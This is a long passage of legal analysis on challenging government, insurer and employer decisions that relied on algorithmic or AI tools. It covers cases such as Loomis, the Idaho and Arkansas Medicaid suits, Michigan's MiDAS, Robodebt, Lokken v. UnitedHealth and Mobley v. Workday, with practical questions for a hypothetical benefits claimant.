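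In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal trial court in Texas let the teachers' procedural due process claim go forward. A teacher facing dismissal is entitled to enough detail to show any error the district has made, and teachers could not find errors in scores they had no way to recalculate. The court did not find that any score was wrong. It suggested that the district stop using secret scores for such decisions, rather than ordering the vendor, SAS, to reveal its formulas. The court dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the system was irrational, because a crude measure can still be rational.

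The ruling only denied the district summary judgment on that one claim, and the parties settled a few months later. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. People who have lost state benefits because of software have since made similar arguments.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) reached the opposite result. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police connected the car with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The scores rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the formula was secret, that they described groups rather than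 him, and that the program used sex as a factor.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the program, but he could not see how it weighed them. The trial judge had also said that he used the scores to confirm a conclusion he had reached on other grounds, and that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. The court accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing.

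But the court limited what judges may do with such scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Any report containing the scores must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores come from group data, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are, and that its developers had designed it for decisions after sentencing.

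The warnings are the least convincing part of the decision. A judge who reads that a program may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders does not learn by how much, or whether it has overstated the defendant's risk. The requirement that judges give independent reasons is more useful, although a judge who has already seen a high score may find such reasons more easily.

Both formulas were secret, so secrecy alone does not explain the different results. Loomis could at least check what went into his score, and his judge gave other reasons for the sentence. In Houston, a teacher could be dismissed because of the score, and one who found bad data could not get it corrected in time. Ms Ortega's position is closer to the teachers'. Her place on the list of 200 came from her score, the file summary behind it left out her hospital stay, and she could not have learned of the omission from a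 letter saying "reassessment". If the official testifies that she looked at each case and would have chosen Ms Ortega anyway, the county can cite *Loomis*, but it would then need to show what the official looked at.

### The questions to ask

A person challenging a government decision that involved an AI output should try to answer these questions, preferably before choosing which constitutional claim to lead with.

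1. Who chose the tool, and who set the test it applied? If an official wrote the prompt, the challenger should get its exact words and any earlier drafts. If the vendor set the test, as SAS did in Houston, the argument from the prompt is weaker and adoption has to do more of the work.

2. Does a forbidden ground appear anywhere in writing? It may be in the prompt, in a keyword list or in the output. Comparing similar cases is a good way to find one, as the two veterans' projects showed. If the output is a bare number, the challenger will usually need evidence of intent or a statute that bans disparate impact.

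3. How did the output get into the final decision? Fox's copied column was close to perfect evidence. In Ms Ortega's case the equivalent would be a spreadsheet showing that the 200 highest scores and the 200 cancelled care packages belong to the same people.

4. Did anyone with the power to reject an output ever reject one, and for what reason? An agency that keeps no record of such decisions will struggle to prove that its review was real. A list of reversals helps it only if the reviewer's reasons concern the cases themselves.

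5. Could the affected person have found a mistake and had it corrected? This requires knowing what went into the score and having a person to complain to. It is also worth asking whether the agency could check the score itself. For due process, the person must also have a protected interest, as Ms Ortega does in her benefits.

6. Would the same thing have happened without the output? The challenger should look for a second list, a budget target or a policy that would have produced the same result, and ask whether that reason was lawful. A due process claim can survive even if the answer is yes. Under *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a person who did not get a fair procedure is entitled to at least nominal damages, which may be a single dollar.

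7. Whom does the law name as the decision-maker? If a statute gives the decision to one official and somebody else made it, the challenger may have a claim that does not depend on the software.

Most of the answers are in documents that only the government has. When the humanities plaintiffs won their preliminary injunction in July 2025, nobody outside the government had shown the court that ChatGPT was involved. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and refused to search DOGE's files, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. In December the judge ordered it to supplement the record, and the roughly 3,700 additional documents it then produced revealed the use of ChatGPT.

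By then, some evidence was gone. McDonald had set his messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete themselves after a few days, even though he expected litigation over the grants, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. McMahon denied the plaintiffs' request for sanctions because they had won without the messages and could not prove that anyone had deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. A challenger with less evidence could lose without such messages, so as soon as the decision arrives, the challenger should send the agency a letter demanding that it preserve its prompts, outputs and chats.

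## Contesting the denial or recovery of benefits

The cases closest to Ms Ortega's are about home care in Idaho and Arkansas. Neither state disputed that the software's figures were the state's own decisions. The claimants argued about the calculation, how the state had adopted it, and whether anyone could challenge the result.

### Idaho's care budgets

Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, pays for some disabled adults in Idaho to live at home instead of in an institution. About 3,600 people took part, each with an annual budget that capped the cost of their care. An assessor visited, filled in a six-page form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and typed the answers into a program. The program started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer. For one woman's 2011 budget, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted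 $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments.

Anyone with the list of amounts and a calculator could have checked this, but the claimants did not have the list. In a complaint quoted by Courthouse News, they alleged unexplained cuts of up to 42%.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state calculated its dollar amounts. Staff began with 3,512 participant records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. They lost more because ID numbers matched nobody or because the entries were unbelievable, such as a $24 million budget for one person. The software could use 733 of the records that remained. The court put the loss at 66%, which fits if the count starts after the first cull; from the full 3,512, the loss is 79%. The state replied that 733 records were still enough statistically.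 That may be so, but the region around Caldwell was badly under-represented, and the judge reasoned that so many known errors pointed to others nobody had found.

The state's own staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants. They had never counted the actual number, and had not recalculated the tool every year as they knew they should. A manager testified that lawyers had advised them to stop testing it during the lawsuit. The state had also abolished a step in which a person reconsidered the budget on request. While that step existed, 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. People who ask for reconsideration usually have a reason, so the tool's overall error rate was probably well below 62%. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, but the judge answered that hundreds of people could still have too little.

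These numbers mattered under the due process test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong result under the existing procedure (and how far a better one would reduce it), and the cost to the government. If a tool is wrong for one person in eight, the risk of a wrong result is high unless appeals catch the errors.

Idaho's appeals process caught few errors in participants' budgets. A manager could raise a budget only to protect the participant's "health and safety", which nobody had defined. Participants who lost at that stage received no reasons, and hearing officers had no power to change a budget. The state did not allow the booklet behind the assessment scores to be used in hearings, because its publisher feared copying. Almost 39% of participants had no guardian, and the state did not specifically pay anyone to help them appeal.

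In March 2016 the judge held that the appeals process violated due process and that the tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". The second holding goes further than the Houston teachers' case, where the court found no particular score wrong and accepted that a crude measure can be rational. The Idaho claimants had the data and the state's own estimates of its errors. The judge ordered written standards, reasons for refusals, a committed helper for each appeal, access to the relevant booklet pages, and a plan to repair the tool and test it regularly. The experts disagreed about how to repair it, so he left that to the parties at first.

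The court awarded no damages in that ruling, but it did award the claimants' lawyers $400,234.26 in interim fees. An injunction had already restored budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the extension of that injunction to the whole class, according to Willamette Law Online's summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). It also held the notices inadequate because they did not explain why budgets had fallen.

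Secrecy became an issue again when Idaho considered a replacement tool whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The state asked the court to let it follow the publisher's policy. A magistrate judge refused in a ruling signed on 23 August 2023, *K.W. by D.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2023). Withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", she wrote, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), whose lawyers represented the claimants.

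Ms Ortega's one-word letter gives less explanation than the Idaho notices did. Her lawyer should also ask the county for any tests of the ranking model on home-care files, and for the number of people whose scores changed after a person rechecked them. If the county never tested the model, that also helps her case.

### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas lost in court over its formula for allocating home care, though no judge had to decide that the formula was inaccurate. Nurses used to decide how many hours of home help each disabled person received. In January 2016 the state merged two care programmes and replaced the nurses' judgement with a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into categories that determine their hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective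 tool.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The Verge reported in 2018 that the vendor had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes problems, and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which mostly lowered people's hours.

The claimants did not have to prove any of that. State law requires an agency to give the public notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment before adopting it. The claimants argued that the new system was a rule adopted without proper notice. The trial judge temporarily barred the state from using it, and the Arkansas Supreme Court affirmed that order in November 2017. On 14 May 2018 the trial judge ruled for the claimants and barred the algorithm until the state adopted it properly. The Associated Press (2018)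 reported that about 8,000 people received care under the programme.

The same week, the department proposed an emergency rule to bring the algorithm back without public notice. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, and the department appealed against the ban, according to the Associated Press (2018). In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order. The chief justice dissented, saying the department had apparently got round the judge's order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

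A rulemaking claim takes little evidence to prove, because the claimant needs the statute and the public notice but no expert or source code. It wins less than a due process claim, since the agency can publish the same formula, collect comments and adopt it. But a few months of restored care matter a great deal to someone who cannot get out of bed alone, and people who comment on a draft formula may spot errors like the missing diabetes codes. Ms Ortega's lawyer could argue that "cut the 200 who cope best" is a general rule. However, state rulemaking statutes often do not cover counties, so the argument may depend on the rules of the particular care programme.

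### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software mainly to recover benefits. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling claims in October 2013. It compared the benefits people had received with their employers' quarterly wage reports, going back six years. A dissenting appeals judge gave an example of the method in the 2023 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, reproduced on FindLaw. Mary Doe draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS spreads the $1,300 evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter, at $100 a week, and therefore classifies her January benefits as improper.

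The system then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. The system automatically found fraud if she chose "I needed the money" or either of two answers saying that someone else had filed or certified the claim. It also found fraud if she did not reply within ten days, which the US Department of Labor found was the usual cause. Many of the people who did not reply had stopped claiming years before, and the letters went to their old addresses. The penalty was four times the benefits, plus interest. If Mary Doe had received $400 four years earlier, she would owe $3,232.

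According to the allegations summarised in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), no person took part in these fraud findings. The state's evidence linked MiDAS to 67,740 findings of fraud. The best-known error rate comes from a state review of 22,427 automatic findings, 93% of which reportedly involved no fraud. The dissenting judge noted that people have since questioned that figure. The claimants argued that the error rate was at least 50%, which would mean that more than 33,000 of the 67,740 findings were false. State auditors also found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number printed on its letters.

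The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. That November the Department of Labor reported that its practices had broken federal law.

### Suing the state, its officials and its contractors

Claimants brought two main lawsuits, which had very different outcomes largely because they named different defendants. In *Bauserman*, claimants sued the agency in Michigan's state courts under the state constitution. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway, then decided in September that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

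In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could claim damages from the state. The agency had argued that unemployment law already gave them other remedies, but the majority found none adequate. It also held that the state, unlike a county sued under section 1983, can be vicariously liable for its agents' constitutional violations, whether or not they were following a policy. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create a right to these damages. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes lets courts award damages, but would have refused them in this case.

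The parties settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) reports that in 2019 the same court had narrowed the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015.

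MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. Of these, 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. After lawyers' fees of about $6.6 million and other costs, about $8.8 million was left for financial losses, or roughly $2,700 per claimant. Another $4.4 million went to hardship such as bankruptcy or eviction. Every claimant was due to receive more than the agency had taken, but most of the people it had accused received nothing from this settlement.

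*Cahoo* was a federal suit under section 1983. That statute does not allow damages against a state itself, so the plaintiffs sued 19 agency employees and three contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let a due process claim go forward, because any reasonable official would have known that stopping benefits without notice and a hearing was unlawful.

FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project, were still defending the case in 2021. Section 1983 applies to "persons", and FAST argued that MiDAS was not one. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, quoting the Sixth Circuit's statement that "MiDAS did not create itself." It also rejected the contractors' arguments that they were not state actors and that the agency alone had caused the harm.

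The evidence against CSG was stronger than the evidence against FAST. CSG had recommended spreading earnings across weeks, and the tender it helped to prepare required a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". The judge thought it entirely foreseeable that an agency would do what its expert adviser recommended. FAST may have had little control over policy, but it had built the letter templates and promised that the system would comply with the law. It also could not claim to have followed instructions in good faith, because state law at the time required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a program did not count as a representative.

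The rulings held that a jury could find the contractors liable, but no jury had done so when the case returned to the Sixth Circuit in 2023. MIRS reported in January 2024 that an unnamed federal lawsuit, possibly this one, had recently settled.

By 2023 the trial judge had refused to certify a class, and the claims against officials had narrowed to four plaintiffs and two senior officials. The Sixth Circuit gave both officials qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established the right they violated. Documents and testimony had shown that none of the four lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency took their money months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal, and no earlier case had held such notices inadequate. The majority called MiDAS hard to defend as policy, but said it would have ruled the same way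 if staff had done all the work.

The judges disagreed about when the agency deprived the four plaintiffs of anything. The majority said it did so when it seized their wages and tax refunds. The dissenting judge placed the deprivation earlier, when the agency declared them guilty and demanded the money after sending them only the misleading questionnaire. The dissent fits the facts better, because the plaintiffs owed between $6,962 and $34,475 on paper before any seizure. Patti Cahoo found her debt on her credit report, and another plaintiff learned of hers only when the agency intercepted her tax refund. But the majority decided only that the officials had no clear warning that the letters were unlawful, and left open whether they were.

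Ms Ortega's position is stronger than the four plaintiffs' on this point. She lost care she was still receiving, and since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court has required a hearing before a state ends welfare payments. A county cannot claim qualified immunity, so she can avoid that defence by suing the county instead of the official who approved the list.

### Robodebt and the averaging error

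Australia made Michigan's arithmetical mistake on a much larger scale. From 2015, under a scheme the public called Robodebt, its government compared the annual income in tax records with the fortnightly earnings that benefit claimants had reported. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year and raised a debt against them. The software was simple, and people would not call it AI today.

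If someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the next 13, the tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules). Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by half of A$900, or A$450. The system therefore calculates that the government overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. But the person received exactly what the law allowed and owes nothing.

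Averaging income works for people who earn the same amount all year, but it gives wrong results for people who move in and out of work, as many benefit claimants do. It could have been a reasonable way to pick files for a person to check, but it was used as proof of a debt, and claimants had to find payslips from years earlier to show that they owed nothing.

The challenge succeeded on the narrow ground that average earnings could not establish a debt, because entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. The government accepted this in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019. The Federal Court declared by consent that the debt claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student, was invalid, as was the government's seizure of her tax refund. The court therefore did not decide any contested argument about automation.

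A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, followed. In June 2021, after the government had agreed to refund the money, Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds, mostly in place of interest. He found that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of that amount. The government did not admit negligence in the settlement, and he did not have to decide whether it had been negligent.

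In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The claimants went back to court with this evidence and alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval. This payment was larger than the earlier one and followed the evidence of what officials knew, although the arithmetic had been public for years.

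### Insurers that promised a clinician's decision

Private insurers do not owe their customers due process, so a patient who loses coverage needs another legal basis for a challenge. Lawyers suing UnitedHealth and Cigna relied on the insurers' own plan documents, which said that clinicians would make the decisions.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run federally funded health plans, mainly for people over 65. Gene Lokken was hospitalized in Wisconsin in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, and then needed further care. UnitedHealth stopped paying for that care, and appeals on his behalf did not restore coverage. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need such care, to override patients' doctors.

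The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if true, this does not mean that the program is wrong 90% of the time, because by the plaintiffs' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and people with strong cases are more likely to. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits that Mr Lokken had these injuries and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies nearly everything alleged about the software.

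The contract claim does not depend on whose act the output was. The patient has to prove that the plan promised a clinician's decision, that no clinician made one, and that a loss followed. An insurer that says the program made the decision admits the breach. In the Colorado case about Pauline Reyher's surgery bill, described earlier, State Farm had promised to pay reasonable expenses, so the court had to decide whether the database's figure was reasonable. The patients in *Lokken* can win even if a prediction was medically sound, although that may reduce their damages.

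The insurer's best answer is that a clinician made the decision and only consulted the program. The dispute then depends on how long the clinician spent on the file, whether they ever departed from the prediction, and whether they were simply inclined to follow the program, a tendency known as automation bias. An insurer can weaken future claims by rewriting its documents, if it is willing to tell customers that software may decide.

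Ms Ortega could use this argument only by analogy. A county handbook that says "a caseworker will assess your needs" is not usually a contract, but if the same sentence appears in a regulation, the county has a legal duty to provide the caseworker.

### What federal law pre-empts

The Medicare statute says that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans replace state law, except for rules on licensing and insurers' solvency. This displacement of state law is called pre-emption. The *Lokken* plaintiffs had pleaded unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith as well as breach of contract, according to Georgetown Law. Judge Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal law pre-empted several of the state claims. He let the contract claims and the related claim for breach of the duty of good faith continue, and later confirmed that they covered only breaches of the plan's own terms, according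 to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

Medicare's regulations require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial made on medical grounds. Oddly, a state-law claim that UnitedHealth fell short of that standard risks pre-emption, but a claim that it broke a similar promise in its own documents does not, because enforcing the promise adds no state standard to the federal ones.

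The promise also has to be in the right document. *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* (Hilton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a different suit, over UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage marketing, because state law could not govern that marketing. The decision does not bind the Minnesota court, but UnitedHealth will probably cite it against a plaintiff who relies on an advertisement.

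*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal case in California, arose under a different statute. Cigna's PxDx program compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it and sends mismatches to company doctors to reject in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials. Cigna said the program sped up payment for routine tests.

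The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs most health plans that private employers provide. It displaces most state-law claims about those plans, including claims of bad faith, but lets members sue in federal court for the benefits their plan promises. Members can therefore enforce a plan's wording about who decides claims under ERISA, though courts usually award only the unpaid benefit, without damages for distress or punitive damages.

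Many plans give the insurer discretion to interpret their wording, in which case a court will overturn only an unreasonable interpretation. Under the plans in *Kisting-Leung*, a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that its process complied. In March 2025 the judge allowed ERISA claims to proceed in part, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that letting an algorithm do the medical director's work contradicted the plans. The judge assessed only the allegations. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists the case with *Lokken* and a similar suit against another insurer, Humana.

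### How far the UnitedHealth case has got

In September 2025 the *Lokken* court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of discovery. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad range of documents about its AI claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) connects the order to the contract theory, because documents about how the company used nH Predict become relevant once the question is whether clinicians made the decisions.

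UnitedHealth has since added a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The defence could matter a good deal if the plaintiffs try to recover part of their premiums on the ground that they paid for clinicians' decisions and did not get them. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The magistrate judge allowed the defence anyway on 1 September 2026 and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

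When UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on 4 September, the court had neither certified a class nor decided whether a clinician or the program ended Mr Lokken's cover.

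## Bringing a claim over automated hiring

Job applicants seldom have a contract with the employer that turned them down, and due process does not bind private companies. They therefore mostly can't use the arguments people have made in disputes over benefits and insurance, and usually have to prove discrimination. The main federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers disability. Before suing, applicants must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces all three, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. That deadline can be hard to meet because applicants may not know that software played any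 part in their rejection.

### An employer's own rule, written into software

An employer is legally responsible for how it selects people, regardless of who built the tool it uses. *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* is a simple example. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified people this way. One applicant applied twice, changing only the date of birth, and got an interview only with the more recent date. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in August 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the allegations.

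The alleged rule did not require AI, although news reports often called this the EEOC's first AI hiring case. If the EEOC was right, someone had typed an age limit into a program, which is a clear case of disparate treatment. Blaming the software would have failed, as it did for State Farm in *Bockhorst*.

An age discrimination claim is harder to bring when nobody has set an age limit in the hiring software. A model trained on an employer's past hires may give an applicant a lower score for a 1995 graduation date, and the recruiter sees only a "low" rating beside the applicant's name.

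### A biased recommendation and an unbiased recruiter

The employer will say that the recruiter made the decision and was not biased against older people. The "cat's paw" rule may defeat that argument if the biased recommendation came from a person. The rule is named after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

Vincent Staub, the plaintiff in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), was a hospital technician and Army reservist whose two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other reported to the head of human resources that he had broken its terms. The head of human resources did not share their resentment, but she relied on the report, looked through his file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of bias, does something intended to get an employee punished and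 that act is a proximate cause of the punishment. The final decision-maker's own judgment does not automatically break the chain of causation, but it does if the reasons for the decision are unrelated to the biased act.

The cat's paw rule carries over only partly to software. Its intent requirement is the harder one to meet, because a model has no motive and does not intend anyone's rejection, so it has no bias in the legal sense. A claimant could look for a biased person further back, such as a manager whose harsh ratings of older candidates became training data. But a manager who rated candidates in 2022 did not intend to have a stranger rejected in 2026, so the proof of intent would probably fail. (If the manager had set a filter to exclude older people, the claimant would have a direct claim and would not need the cat's paw rule.) The causation requirement fits much better, because a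 recruiter does not make an independent decision just by opening a file already marked "low" and agreeing with the label.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites *Staub* for the broader proposition that a biased input can remain actionable after a human ratifies it. It introduces the case with "cf.", which signals support only by analogy, and that seems the right weight. For most applicants, disparate impact is the better claim because it does not require proof of a discriminatory motive. An employer also cannot defeat it merely by showing that the final result was fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court still let the Black employees who had failed the test challenge it.

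### What a gap in the numbers proves

Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply to one employer, and its screening advances 200 of the younger group and 120 of the older. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.6.

The 1978 federal guidelines treat a selection-rate ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for enforcement and does not define discrimination. The guidelines cover only race, sex and ethnic group and expressly exclude age, so an older applicant can cite the four-fifths figure only as a familiar benchmark.

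The ratio doesn't account for group size. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap is about 4.9 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large roughly once in a million times. Courts have often treated a gap of two or three standard deviations as suspicious. With 50 people in each group, the same rates would mean that 10 people advance from one group and 6 from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

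Even if a gap is certainly real, the model may not have caused it. For example, the employer might also have required a certificate that colleges first offered in 2010, and filtered out applicants without it before the model scored anyone.

| Stage | Under 40 | 40 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Held the certificate | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Advanced by the model, out of those who held it | 200 (22%) | 120 (20%) | 0.9 |
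| Advanced, out of all who applied | 20% | 12% | 0.6 |

Nearly all of the gap now comes from the certificate requirement, which the employer chose. The applicants may have a good claim against the employer over that requirement, but almost none over the model. A defence lawyer will look for this kind of explanation. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, argues that a very quick rejection may simply reflect an employer's own "knockout" criteria.

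If the claimant does tie the gap to a specific practice, the employer can still justify it. Under Title VII, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can respond by showing a less discriminatory alternative. In an age case, the employer must prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The table also doesn't identify the 80 additional older people who would have advanced at equal rates, which matters when the court awards back pay.

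### Workday as the employers' agent

An applicant rejected by many employers that use the same hiring software may prefer to sue the software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. The judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 and let him amend it.

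Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 12 July 2024) explains why the second version could go ahead. Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because an employment agency finds workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted his other argument, that Workday was an agent of the employers. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and federal appeals courts elsewhere have let people sue a company that performs a function employers traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Lin saw no reason in the statutes to treat a company differently for rejecting them with software.

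She used the example of a 1982 case in which a benefits administrator's calculations disadvantaged women. She wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

Under Lin's order, a software maker is not the employer's agent if its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire, as when an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40. Workday's software allegedly did more than carry out the employer's criteria "in a rote way". Lin sometimes wrote of delegating work to an "automated agent", but the legal agent in her reasoning is Workday, a company. The software is Workday's tool, so her theory does not conflict with the instrument rule.

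At this stage Mobley needed only plausible allegations. He alleged that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that no person had read the application. He also alleged that every employer he applied to, across several industries, had rejected him, including for a role that matched the contract work he was already doing at the same company.

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims. He had plausibly alleged that the software could infer his race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation in 1995. That meant the software could have discriminated, but he alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended it to. The dismissal limited the damages he could seek, because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Lin said he could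 ask to restore the claims if discovery produced evidence of intent.

At the hearing, Lin had put a harder hypothetical to Workday, in which a vendor knows that its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college but the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability nobody would be liable. That may go slightly too far, since a claimant could argue under *Staub* that an employer is liable for acting on a biased vendor's recommendations even if it did not know of the bias. But *Staub* was about supervisors, and extending it to an outside supplier would be a considerable step, so holding the vendor liable as an agent is simpler.

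### The age collective

Age claims use a "collective action", which people must opt in to join, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. In May 2025 the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed notice to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

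Under Lin's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and the result must not have been a recommendation to hire. The result must also have reached the employer or been an automatic rejection. For example, a tool called Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Somebody marked "low" could qualify even if a recruiter made the final decision. Lin left the parties to agree on the cutoff.

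Workday objected that its customers use the features in different ways, and that many applicants lacked the qualifications for the jobs. Lin answered that the software's effect on applicants over 40 was a question common to all of them. To get an order stopping the practice, an applicant only has to show that they competed on unequal terms and mean to apply again. An applicant's qualifications could matter later, for damages.

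The order quotes Workday's estimate that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. Chang describes the collective as covering about that many applications. That overstates its size, because the estimate was made without applying any of the limits in the collective's definition, as Lin pointed out, and it counted applications, not people. In July 2025 Lin expanded the collective to include applicants whom two more tools, Spotlight and Fetch, had scored or ranked. Both tools came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

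The standard for preliminary certification is lenient. Certification only means that people receive notice and may join, and the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective after discovery.

### The ruling of June 2026 and the reports about it

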